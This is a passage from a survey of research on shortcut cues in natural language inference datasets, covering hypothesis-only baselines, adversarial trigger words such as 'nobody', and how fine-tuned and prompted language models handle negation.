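| Separate encoding | blanked out | 66.0% | 33.7% |
| Premise first | normal | 90.1% | 65.6% |
| Premise first | blanked out | 56.7% | 34.7% |

Without a premise, both networks still did far better than chance on Easy examples. Tsuchiya concluded that on these examples they predict labels from the hypothesis and do not perform inference. That conclusion is too strong, because their scores on the Easy subset fell by 22 and 33 points when the premises were blanked out. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) also object to tests that remove part of the input, because a model may behave unusually on input unlike anything in its training. Its answers without a premise may therefore not show how it handles a real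 one.

### Why Hard examples may be harder anyway

The Hard subset of SNLI collects examples whose clues point to the wrong label, though later papers often treat it as SNLI with the clues removed. Gururangan and colleagues noted that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailment examples, making it a clue against contradiction. A model's drop in accuracy on the Hard subset therefore reflects a change from helpful clues to misleading ones, and exaggerates how much accuracy the model would lose if the clues merely disappeared.

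Doubtful labels are probably also more common in the Hard subset. In about 7% of the pairs that several people labelled, the majority overruled the person who wrote the hypothesis. The wording of such a hypothesis tends to match the label its writer had in mind, so a hypothesis-only classifier will usually get it wrong. If it got a quarter of them right, these pairs would make up about 16% of the Hard subset and less than 3% of the Easy one. The figure of a quarter is a guess, and Gururangan and colleagues give no agreement figures for the two subsets.

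Ambiguity alone can lower scores this far. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) used a collection of about 1,500 SNLI pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The pairs were unusually difficult, and the new majority label differed from the original in 25% of them. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in the study, matched the original label on 64.6% of the pairs and the new one on 67.3%. Both figures are below DIIN's score on the Hard subset, although Llama is a far more capable model.

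A better check is to give both subsets to a model not fine-tuned on SNLI. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, using 276 Easy and 285 Hard examples. The paper also tested a RoBERTa model fine-tuned for NLI and a simple rule that ranks hypotheses by how many words and phrases they share with the premise.

| Method | Easy | Hard | Change |
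|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 98.9% | 83.1% | −15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 85.6% | −10.7 |
| Word overlap | 39.1% | 44.6% | +5.5 |

GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned on the task, lost 10.7 points on the Hard subset. Its largest loss was on neutral examples, from 94.3% to 74.3%, compared with a drop from 98.9% to 92.1% on contradictions. SNLI's annotators also agreed least on the neutral label. This suggests that the Hard subset contains more debatable examples, and that much of RoBERTa's larger gap would remain even if it had learned no clues.

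The evidence is inconclusive. GPT-4o may have learned the clues if SNLI was in its pretraining data, which OpenAI has not published. The samples are also so small that each gap has a margin of error of about five points, so the difference between the two models could be chance. The neutral score on the Hard subset comes from only about 70 examples. The word-overlap rule scores 5.5 points higher on Hard examples, but this difference is not significant with samples of this size, although Ignatev and colleagues take it as a sign that the subset has a clue of its own.

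Ignatev and colleagues also replaced every premise with "Something is happening." RoBERTa then scored 51.4% on Easy examples and 28.1% on Hard ones. It was still using clues in the hypotheses, but it had lost almost half its accuracy on the Easy examples, which supposedly need no premise.

### Language models without training on SNLI

Developers of recent language models rarely publish SNLI scores. Madaan and colleagues found that, among the papers announcing major large language models, only the one for GPT-3 included an NLI result, and that was on a different dataset. They tested six models from Meta and Mistral AI on SNLI's development set, using base versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. All six did poorly when the prompt contained only the question. One worked example improved their scores sharply, and the gains levelled off at about ten examples. The examples probably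 help by showing the models the answer format and SNLI's conventions.

Ignatev and colleagues ran GPT-4o on only a sample of the test set. Weighting its Easy and Hard scores by the size of the two subsets gives an estimate of about 93% for the whole set. The same calculation gives 94% for their RoBERTa model, but Srikanth and Rudinger's RoBERTa scored 91% on the whole test set, so the sample seems slightly easier than average and GPT-4o's true score is probably a little lower than the estimate. The best fine-tuned result that Ignatev and colleagues cite is 94.7%, from a version of Google's T5 with additional synthetic training data.

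These language models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are best treated as a minimum for current models. There may be little left to gain, because many of the remaining errors are disputable. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest Llama model's mistakes on MultiNLI and found some room for interpretation in every one. They also checked whether memorised test examples had raised the scores of two Llama-style models they trained themselves, and found almost no sign of it.

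Models with high scores can still be inconsistent. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) replaced a word shared by the premise and hypothesis, such as "girl", with another plausible word in both places. The change preserves the reasoning and is meant to leave the usual clues in place. Models did about as well on the individual variants as on the originals, but their scores fell considerably when an example counted as correct only if they also got most of its variants right. Because the variants were designed to keep the clues, missing clues are unlikely to explain these errors.

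### Clues that need both sentences

A dataset can contain artifacts even if a hypothesis-only classifier fails on it. Feng and colleagues showed this with two artificial datasets. For the first, they made three copies of each SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. Every hypothesis now appears equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance. A model that also receives the premise can score 100% by copying one word.

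A classifier trained only on premises would expose that trick, so in their second dataset neither the premise nor the hypothesis alone reveals the label. They put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and another in the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination determines the label.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
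| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and column contains every label once, so either code word alone leaves all three labels equally likely. Knowing both is enough to determine the label without any understanding of language.

Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. They gave a BERT classifier the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% with the full premise. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only classifier predicted entailment, but the model given the extra word correctly predicted contradiction. Several of the most similar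 training examples paired a premise about a child smiling at a camera with a false hypothesis about a child crying.

Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because a person would find the single word "camera" useless. But some of the nouns carry relevant meaning. In their other example, the noun "train" comes from a premise about a boy and his toy train, and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. Some of the 15% may therefore reflect ordinary, though very incomplete, use of the premise. The logical point does not depend on this figure. For instance, SICK's score at the majority baseline rules out only the clues that Naive Bayes could have learned from SICK's hypotheses.

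### Whether full models take the shortcut

A model does not necessarily use every clue that a hypothesis-only classifier can find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful classifier of this kind "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it". Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. Someone who sees only part of each example has to use the giveaways, but someone who sees the whole example may still learn the task properly.

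To test this, they took SNLI test examples that a classifier had labelled correctly from shallow clues. The classifier was either a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis or a fastText model given both sentences. For each of the six possible label changes, they rewrote the premises of 50 examples to make the new label correct, leaving the hypotheses unchanged. One researcher wrote the edits, and the other labelled the results without knowing the intended labels. Their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.78.

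In one example, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise has a girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which makes the hypothesis a contradiction. In the edited premise the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and score close to zero on the edited set. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the original SNLI, without any edited examples, got these scores:

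| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. Srikanth and Rudinger also ran the fastText model with both sentences to check that the edits had not introduced simple new word clues. It scored 16%. They concluded that a strong hypothesis-only score is a warning that models might ignore the premise, not proof that they do. Proebsting and Poliak accept this as a limitation of their own hypothesis-only results.

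The result shows that SNLI models do not simply ignore the premise, but they may still rely partly on clues in the hypothesis. The same RoBERTa model scored 91% on the ordinary test set, 18 points higher than on the edited examples. It also mislabeled most of the originally neutral hypotheses that the new premise made true. Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a detail, and the model may have kept treating such details as unconfirmed even when the premise confirmed them.

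Elazar and colleagues replied with a larger automatic test. They took examples for which a model had predicted entailment or contradiction, replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset, and counted how often the prediction changed. An unrelated premise should usually make the answer neutral, so a model that uses the premise should nearly always change its prediction. Models fine-tuned on RTE, a small dataset whose hypotheses give only weak clues to the label, changed their predictions 97% to 100% of the time. For twelve models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, the figure ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%.

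However, models did not always ignore the rest of the input when one part contained strong clues to the answer. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, models given only part of the input scored very well, but models trained on the full input changed their answers at least 97% of the time. Elazar and colleagues conclude that reliance on partial input depends on the dataset.

Elazar and colleagues also tested GPT-3 by prompting it instead of fine-tuning it. With no examples in the prompt, it changed its MultiNLI predictions 92.9% of the time but had an accuracy of only 53.7%. With nine examples, accuracy rose to 77.4%, but the model became less sensitive to the premise, changing its predictions 62.0% of the time. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised parts of the benchmark.

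The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. RoBERTa-base changed its prediction for 73.4% of the swapped MultiNLI premises in Elazar and colleagues' study, and it gave the correct new label for 73% of Srikanth and Rudinger's edited SNLI examples. Srikanth and Rudinger compare their figure with the score near zero expected from a model that ignores premises, while Elazar and colleagues compare theirs with the 100% expected from a model that always uses them. Both results fit a model that usually uses the premise but sometimes relies on the hypothesis alone.

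The reply does not cover SNLI. Elazar and colleagues left it out because, when they checked 50 SNLI hypotheses with random premises, the correct label was neutral for only 70% of them. SNLI treats both sentences as descriptions of the same photo, so mismatched captions often count as contradictions, and a model that still answered "contradiction" after the premise was replaced would often be right.

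Neither study isolates negation. A third of Srikanth and Rudinger's 300 examples were originally contradictions, and the model did best on these, getting 90% right when the new label was entailment. But only about 3% of SNLI's contradictions contain "no", "not" or "n't", so probably no more than a handful of the edited hypotheses did. A model could pass this test and still answer "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "nobody".

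## Test pairs built to separate negation from contradiction

Researchers have built pairs that contain negation but are often entailments or neutral, to test whether SNLI models compare the two sentences or just rely on negation words. Models trained on SNLI do badly on most of these pairs, though not always because they predict "contradiction". Adding "nobody" at the start of a hypothesis changes almost every prediction to contradiction, but adding "not" to both sentences often leaves the prediction unchanged.

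A low score on such a test can have causes other than a learned link between negation and contradiction. The edit may have changed the correct label, or the model may have failed because the new sentence is longer or stranger than those in its training data. These problems are most common in tests that insert words into existing hypotheses, and tests built from grammatical sentences avoid many of them.

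### Adding a phrase that is always true

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) began *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* by reading 100 mistakes that a leading model of the time had made on MultiNLI. They attributed 13% of the mistakes to negation words that led the model to answer "contradiction". In one example, the premise is that enthusiasm for a Broadway production of *The Lion King* is dwindling, and the hypothesis is that the show "is no longer enthusiastically attended". The correct label is entailment.

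They then added the words "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. The phrase is always true, so joining it to a hypothesis with "and" cannot change the correct label. The average accuracy of six models still fell by 23 points, from about 71% to 47%.

Most of that drop had nothing to do with negation. When Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" instead, average accuracy still fell to 53%. The negated phrase lowered accuracy by only about six more points, and even those may not be due to "not", because the phrase also contains "false" and is one word longer. The odd wording gave people little trouble, as annotators who saw pairs ending in "and true is true" agreed with the original label 91% of the time.

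Unexpectedly, the models wrongly answered "neutral" more often than before, but did not mislabel more entailments and neutral pairs as contradictions. Naik and colleagues suggest that the extra words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise, and that the models treated similarity as a sign of entailment. The test is good evidence that irrelevant words can confuse these models, but it does not show that "not" makes them predict contradiction.

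Training on the phrase did not solve the problem either, because the retrained network learned to ignore only that phrase. Naik and colleagues retrained one of the networks with "and false is not true" added to a copy of every training example. Its accuracy on hypotheses containing that phrase rose from 51% to 69%, but it was only 49% on hypotheses with "green is not red" added instead.

### Putting one word in front

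In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for single words that would change an SNLI model's predictions when placed in front of any hypothesis. They started with "the" and used the model's gradients, which estimate how a change in the input affects the output, to find words that made a chosen wrong label more likely. They searched on the development set with DAM and ESIM, two of the networks from the Hard and Easy comparison, then tried the words on the test set.

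The table shows how DAM labelled the test set's entailments after the insertion of each word.

| Word in front of the hypothesis | Entailment (correct) | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 89.5% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| "nobody" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| "never" | 1.1% | 3.0% | 95.9% |
| "sad" | 0.5% | 94.2% | 5.3% |
| "championship" | 0.1% | 98.4% | 1.5% |

"Nobody" also turned 91.5% of the neutral examples into contradictions. It worked just as well on a version of DAM that used different word representations and that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of the search. That model's accuracy on entailments fell from 90.9% to 0.5%.

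Unlike the stress test, this experiment does show predictions moving to contradiction, but words other than negations have the same effect. When Wallace and colleagues put words with a high PMI for contradiction in front of entailments, DAM's accuracy fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". Words typical of neutral hypotheses, such as "sad", moved predictions to neutral instead. The models seem to have learned many associations between words and labels, including the one between negation and contradiction.

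"Not" is an exception among the negation words. Wallace and colleagues found it when they searched for words that would push predictions towards entailment, and its PMI with entailment is higher than that of 95% of words. Attacks towards entailment mostly failed, so "not" is at best a weak sign of that label. But its ranking suggests that "no" and "n't" account for much of the link with contradiction that Dasgupta and colleagues found when they counted all three together.

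It is less clear whether these insertions preserve the correct label. Hossain and colleagues say they do, which is reasonable for "and false is not true" but doubtful for single words. "Nobody a man is playing a guitar" is ungrammatical, and a reader might well interpret it as a denial. Other insertions produce normal sentences with a new meaning. Adding "no" before "People are outdoors" turns an entailment into a contradiction, and adding "sad" may make it neutral. A model should change its answer when an insertion changes the correct label in this way.

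These cases cannot explain why "nobody" changed almost every prediction, since adding it to the hypothesis rarely produces a grammatical sentence. The experiment shows that one word can outweigh the rest of the input, but not how often a model would misjudge an ordinary sentence containing that word.

### Comparisons with "not"

Dasgupta and colleagues avoided odd wording by using comparisons, in which word order can determine the label. Given the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man", the hypothesis "The woman is not more cheerful than the man" is a contradiction. The hypothesis "The man is not more cheerful than the woman" uses the same words but is an entailment.

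The test set contains 14,670 such pairs, half of them entailments and half contradictions. "Not" is equally common with both labels, and a model that uses only which words are present can get at most half the pairs right. InferSent, a sentence-encoding network trained on SNLI, scored 84.8% on SNLI's test set but only 45.2% on these pairs. A simple model that averages word vectors and ignores word order scored 49.0%.

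InferSent predicted contradiction more often than the other label, but not every time, or it would have scored exactly 50%. Dasgupta and colleagues also tested it on two sets of comparisons without "not", each again split equally between the two labels.

| Difference between premise and hypothesis | InferSent's accuracy | Its usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| at most word order | 50.4% | entailment |
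| "more" in one, "less" in the other | 50.4% | contradiction |
| "not" in only one of them | 45.2% | contradiction |

When the two sentences contained exactly the same words, InferSent nearly always labeled the pair "entailment", so adding "not" had a large effect on its predictions. But swapping "more" for "less", which involves no negation, had at least as large an effect. InferSent may have learned a broader rule, that a hypothesis is a contradiction if it nearly copies the premise but includes an opposing word.

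InferSent's failure on all three sets also suggests that it could not interpret comparisons at all. "More", "less" and "than" are more common in these pairs than in SNLI, so the direction of its errors is better evidence about negation than its low score is. InferSent solved nearly all the pairs once Dasgupta and colleagues added similar ones to its training data, so the network's design did not cause the failure.

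### Negating the main verb

The comparisons all follow one template, whereas Hossain and colleagues started with 500 ordinary SNLI pairs. They added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, making 1,500 new pairs. They did the same with MultiNLI and RTE. Two people labelled each new pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement on the SNLI pairs was high (kappa = 0.81).

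One original pair has the premise "Two people are working on computers" and the hypothesis "Two people are near the computers", which SNLI labels as entailment. Adding "not" to the hypothesis makes the pair a contradiction. Adding it to the premise, or to both sentences, makes the pair neutral, because people who are not working on computers may or may not be near them.

The table gives the labels of the new SNLI pairs and the accuracy of three pretrained models fine-tuned on the original SNLI. XLNet is a language model from the same period as BERT and RoBERTa.

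| Sentence with the added "not" | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | RoBERTa | XLNet | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | 6.0% | 62.0% | 32.0% | 46.4% | 39.8% | 32.6% |
| Hypothesis | 21.4% | 37.6% | 41.0% | 63.6% | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Both | 22.2% | 69.8% | 8.0% | 45.8% | 47.2% | 41.8% |
| All new pairs | 16.5% | 56.5% | 27.0% | 51.9% | 51.5% | 44.4% |

All three models had scored about 90% on SNLI's development set and did equally well on its few pairs with negation. On the new pairs, they did worse than a program that always answers "neutral", which would score 56.5%, a problem that testing on SNLI's own negated pairs had not revealed.

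When Hossain and colleagues negated hypotheses regardless of their labels, 41% of the results were contradictions, compared with at least 58% of the SNLI hypotheses that already contain "no", "not" or "n't". Negation itself produces somewhat more contradictions than entailments, but the workers' choice of when to use it seems to have added a good deal to the imbalance.

The models' accuracy limits how closely they can have followed the cue, though it does not show which wrong labels they chose. A model that always answered "contradiction" would get 8.0% of the doubly negated pairs right. BERT got 41.8%, so it must have given another answer for at least a third of them. On pairs with a negated hypothesis, always answering "contradiction" would score 41.0%, and all three models did much better. They may still have predicted contradiction too often, but they did not predict it for every pair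 with a "not".

Hossain and colleagues then added 70% of the new pairs to the original training data and tested the models on the rest. On the SNLI pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 75.3%, XLNet's from 53.1% to 74.2% and BERT's from 43.3% to 69.1%. On the MultiNLI pairs, accuracy rose by only three to six points, and no model scored above 70.4%. Hossain and colleagues conclude that models may be unable to learn the intricacies of negation in MultiNLI's longer and more varied texts.

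The mix of labels may also have contributed to this difference. The most common label accounts for 79% of the new RTE pairs, 57% of the SNLI pairs and 39% of the MultiNLI pairs. Models improved by more than 20 points on RTE and SNLI, where learning to give the most common label would help, and very little on MultiNLI, where it would not. Some of the improvement on the SNLI pairs may therefore have come from learning that "neutral" is usually right.

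### Reversing an entailment

Adding "not" can reverse the direction of an entailment, and a model that handles negation correctly should predict the reversal. If three children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, but children holding plants may not be holding flowers. With "not" added, children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers, but children who are not holding flowers may be holding some other plant.

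Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, built the Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI) dataset from this pattern. They took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one. Both sentences contain "not" in 1,202 of the 2,678 pairs, and neither does in the rest. Each set is half entailment and half neutral. Every replacement noun already appears in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary should not be a problem.

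They tested four models trained on SNLI. CBOW is a simple network that ignores word order, and BiLSTM reads each sentence in both directions.

| Model | SNLI test set | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% |
| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% |

BERT's 2.2% accuracy is far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT gave negated pairs the labels that would be correct without "not". Its labels reflected how the nouns were related but didn't account for negation reversing that relationship.

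The score has another possible explanation. Contradiction is never the correct label in MoNLI, so a model that answered "contradiction" to every negated pair would also score close to zero, unless Geiger and colleagues counted that answer as neutral. A later dataset, *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), helps to rule this out, at least for a similar model. It contains six versions of each negated MoNLI example, which vary in the number of negations and whether they apply to the replaced noun.

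In one version, for instance, the cowboy "did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse". The "not" doesn't affect whether he fell, so the answer is the same as without it. The answer also stays the same when two negations cancel out, as in "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse." She and colleagues tested DeBERTa, a more recent pretrained model, after fine-tuning it on MultiNLI and two other NLI datasets but not on SNLI. They then fine-tuned it on MoNLI as well.

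| Negation in both sentences | Effect on the answer | DeBERTa | DeBERTa with MoNLI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 82.0% | 96.2% |
| one, elsewhere in the sentence | none | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| two, elsewhere in the sentence | none | 81.5% | 99.5% |
| two that cancel out | none | 91.0% | 8.9% |
| one that applies to the noun | reversed | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| one that applies and one elsewhere | reversed | 5.0% | 100.0% |

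DeBERTa did well on the negated versions where ignoring negation gives the right answer and failed on the rest. If negation had made it answer "contradiction", it would have failed on all of them.

Geiger and colleagues attribute BERT's failure to its training data, because only 38 SNLI examples have negation in both sentences. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference, perhaps because few of them involve this kind of reasoning. Training on part of the negated MoNLI set raised BERT's accuracy to 90.0% on negated pairs with nouns held out of that training, while its SNLI score stayed at 90.5%. ESIM reached 96.2% on the held-out pairs, but its SNLI score fell to 56.9%. Geiger and colleagues also altered the retrained BERT's internal states to investigate how it reached its answers.

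A model can still score high on MoNLI without fully grasping negation. After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa was right every time a single negation applied to the noun, but only 8.9% of the time when two negations cancelled out. It had apparently learned to reverse its answer for one negation, but not that a second negation cancels the first.

Adding "nobody" to the hypothesis leads SNLI models to predict contradiction, but BERT labels MoNLI pairs as if "not" were absent. This may be because models learn to associate contradiction with negation that appears in only one of the two sentences. Wallace and colleagues put negation only in the hypothesis, as SNLI's workers usually did when they denied a caption. In MoNLI, both sentences contain "not" and differ only in the noun. This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiments used different models and different negation words.

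### Language models that ignore negation

General language models, trained to predict text instead of NLI labels, often ignore negation too. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) had several of them complete sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of". A model that ignores "n't" will suggest "painkiller" or "drug". Each model's score was the share of the probability assigned to its top guesses that went to words on a list of wrong answers, so lower is better. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.083. GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 0.172, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 0.195.

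The larger models also did worse within one family of smaller models. Truong and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to negation. Differences in knowledge could explain part of the trend, since a small model that has not learned that ibuprofen is a painkiller will not complete the sentence with "painkiller", whether or not it contains "n't". But the models also did much worse when the prompt began with the corresponding positive sentence. They tended to repeat its last word after the negated version, which is harder to explain by a lack of knowledge.

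Truong and colleagues also tested the models on NLI questions without giving them worked examples. On the negated SNLI pairs from Hossain and colleagues, GPT-J scored 31.6% and GPT-3 26.7%, no better than guessing among three labels. InstructGPT scored 64.0%, or 67.3% when the prompt mentioned that the question required reasoning about negation. RoBERTa had scored 51.9% on the same pairs after fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of SNLI examples. The comparison is not quite fair because InstructGPT is far larger and, as Truong and colleagues point out, its undisclosed training data may have included similar questions.

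InstructGPT scored 47.0% on 200 MoNLI examples, no better than chance. A reminder about negation lowered its score to 40.0%. Its successor, ChatGPT, made the same mistake as BERT in an explanation, treating "not owning a dog" as implying "not owning an animal".

She and colleagues found a similar pattern with InstructGPT on their six-version test. With the best prompt, which included examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, InstructGPT was right 89% to 99% of the time when ignoring negation still gave the correct answer. It was right 69% of the time when one negation reversed the answer, and 43% when the sentence also contained an irrelevant negation.

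The question format seems to be part of the problem. She et al. wrote 74 sets of short, unfinished stories whose sensible endings depend on a negation. In one, Glen either is or is not a fan of learning maths and then finds out that his new school requires calculus. InstructGPT wrote a suitable ending 92% of the time without examples and 95% with them. It could account for negation when continuing a story, though it often failed to when judging how two separate sentences relate.

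Negation that applies to only part of a sentence is also difficult. The 2023 tests of InstructGPT included 258 pairs from *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022). For example, "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed" means that she did feel betrayed. About a third of the hypotheses under each label contain no negation, so negation is almost useless as a clue to the label. InstructGPT labelled 64.7% of the pairs correctly, whereas always answering "contradiction" would score 45.3%.

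### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly used tasks other than NLI. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) trained BERT and RoBERTa further to improve their handling of negation. In one exercise, the models had to judge whether a sentence could follow another after a program had added or removed a "not". The main test was CondaQA, which has about 14,000 questions on Wikipedia passages. Crowd workers created versions of these passages by rewording a negated statement, removing the negation or changing what it applied to.

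The larger BERT model answered 48.5% of the questions correctly before the extra training and 51.9% after the sentence-order exercise. The share of questions it answered correctly for every version of the passage rose from 3.6% to 11.1%. Rezaei and Blanco also report improvements on the negated NLI pairs from Hossain and colleagues. These gains show that extra training can help, but they don't show whether the models had predicted "contradiction" too often.

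In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested whether models could find negation words and mark the part of the sentence each one affects. They gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, a newer model with about 4 billion parameters, ten worked examples in the prompt. GPT-J found the negation word in 62.0% of sentences and Qwen3-4B in 64.3%. Qwen3-4B was right 76.0% of the time when asked to copy out the affected part, but only 32.6% of the time when asked for just the last word of that part. Results that vary this much with the answer format are a poor measure of how well a model understands negation.

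Both studies used small models, so their scores don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do. Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer systems, after ChatGPT did well on a small number of their difficult examples.

None of these recent tests shows a contradiction bias in models that have not trained on SNLI, but most could not have detected one. The tests that have models complete sentences, answer questions or mark the scope of a "not" do not use the three NLI labels. MoNLI and the six-version test have only entailment and neutral as correct answers, and She and colleagues counted every reply from InstructGPT other than "yes" as neutral. The negated pairs from Hossain and colleagues would be more suitable because they include all three labels, but the published results for InstructGPT give only accuracy. A test for this bias would need to report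 how many entailment and neutral pairs a model labelled as contradictions, with and without the added "not".

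## Which words and internal features drive the prediction

Accuracy on test pairs shows how often a model gets negation wrong, but usually not why, so researchers have looked for the input words and parts of the network that produce a prediction. Deleting words one at a time shows that "nobody" is the most important word for the model's prediction in the SNLI contradictions that contain it. That alone does not prove that the model is using a shortcut, because a careful reader would need the word too. Experiments on BERT's internals show that it can partly learn how negation interacts with word meaning, but only with extra training on negation.

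### Leaving out one word at a time

The simplest way to score a word's importance is to delete it and see how much the model's probability for its predicted label falls:

importance(word) = p(label given the full input) − p(label given the input without the word)

Suppose a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.95 for a pair with the hypothesis "nobody is singing", and 0.40 after someone deletes "nobody". The word's importance is the difference, 0.55. A negative importance means the word lowered the label's probability.

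Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, argued that a network's probabilities are a poor guide to its uncertainty because networks can be highly confident about meaningless input. They instead measured how well the training data support a prediction. They ran every training example through the trained network and stored the resulting internal vectors and predicted label. For a new example, they found the 75 stored examples with the most similar vectors at each layer they used. The conformity score is the share of these neighbours that have the label predicted for the new example, and a word's importance is how much that score falls when the word is deleted.

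Their SNLI network, a bidirectional LSTM, used two layers for this comparison, so each example had 150 neighbours. If 147 of them were contradictions with "nobody" in the sentence, but only 60 were without it, the word's importance would be 58 percentage points. Classifying by neighbours was 81.0% accurate, compared with 81.2% for the ordinary network.

A test on film reviews suggests that the neighbour version takes more account of context. Wallace and colleagues put "terribly" before a word of praise in 66 positive reviews, as in "terribly charismatic". The probability version nearly always ranked "terribly" as the most negative word or close to it, with an average rank of 1.68, compared with 7.9 in the neighbour version.

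They then scored the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of each SNLI label. For each word, they took the validation examples that contained it and had the label it is typical of, and ranked the words in each example from most important (1) to least. The table gives the average ranks for all five contradiction words and some of the others.

| Word | Usual label | Rank by neighbours | Rank by probability |
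|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "cat" | contradiction | 1.42 | 3.62 |
| "sleeping" | contradiction | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| "tv" | contradiction | 1.92 | 3.74 |
| "no" | contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| "tall" | neutral | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| "sad" | neutral | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| "animal" | entailment | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| "outside" | entailment | 4.08 | 4.80 |

Both methods ranked "nobody" first every time, though the validation set probably contains only about 30 contradictions with the word. Both ranked "no" last of the five contradiction words, behind "sleeping", "cat" and "tv", which are unrelated to negation.

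Wallace and colleagues take the higher ranks in the neighbour column as a sign that their method is better at exposing learned biases. That reasoning is partly circular because it assumes that the network relies on the known artifacts, which the ranks are supposed to show. The method can also miss a cue when the sentence contains another one, because if either word is deleted, the other still strongly supports the prediction.

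Their individual examples are more persuasive. One premise describes two dogs at the edge of the ocean with a wave under them, and the hypothesis is "the pets are sleeping on the grass." The network correctly predicted contradiction, but almost all the importance fell on "sleeping". Without that word, the hypothesis would still put the dogs on grass instead of in the water, so removing it should hardly reduce support for contradiction in a model that compared the two scenes.

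In another example, the premise mentions a man in a blue shirt and the hypothesis says he is wearing a black one. The network wrongly predicted entailment, and "wearing" was important to that prediction. The colour did not have the same importance, although it should have determined the answer.

### Why an important negation word may not be a shortcut

Negation words are harder to interpret than "sleeping". If the premise describes a man singing, deleting "nobody" from "nobody is singing" removes the contradiction, so a model that understood both sentences would also change its prediction. Hossain and colleagues checked SNLI's negated contradictions and found that this is usually the case.

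Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe the problem with two probabilities from the study of causation:

- The **probability of necessity** is the chance that the correct label would change if a word were replaced, among examples that have both the word and the label.
- The **probability of sufficiency** is the chance that adding the word would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

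In one example, the premise is that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow". The word "not" is necessary here, because the contradiction disappears without it. It is not sufficient, because many other sentences with "not" are true or undecided. Some contradictions also don't depend on "not". If the premise is that a woman was happy, the hypothesis that she angrily remarked "This will not work!" is a contradiction because of "angrily", with or without the "not".

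A model has learned a shortcut if it treats negation as sufficient for contradiction. Deleting a word tests only whether the model needs it, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that such a test cannot measure robustness to a word that the correct answer also depends on. Researchers also need pairs that contain negation but have labels other than contradiction, like those in the previous section. However, changing the label means changing other words, and the model may fail on those instead. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this problem with word overlap, a clue to entailment. BERT correctly labelled 82.5% of the misleading high-overlap pairs in one test set and 12.9% in another, which used constructions that are rare in the training data.

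### Removing negation without changing the label

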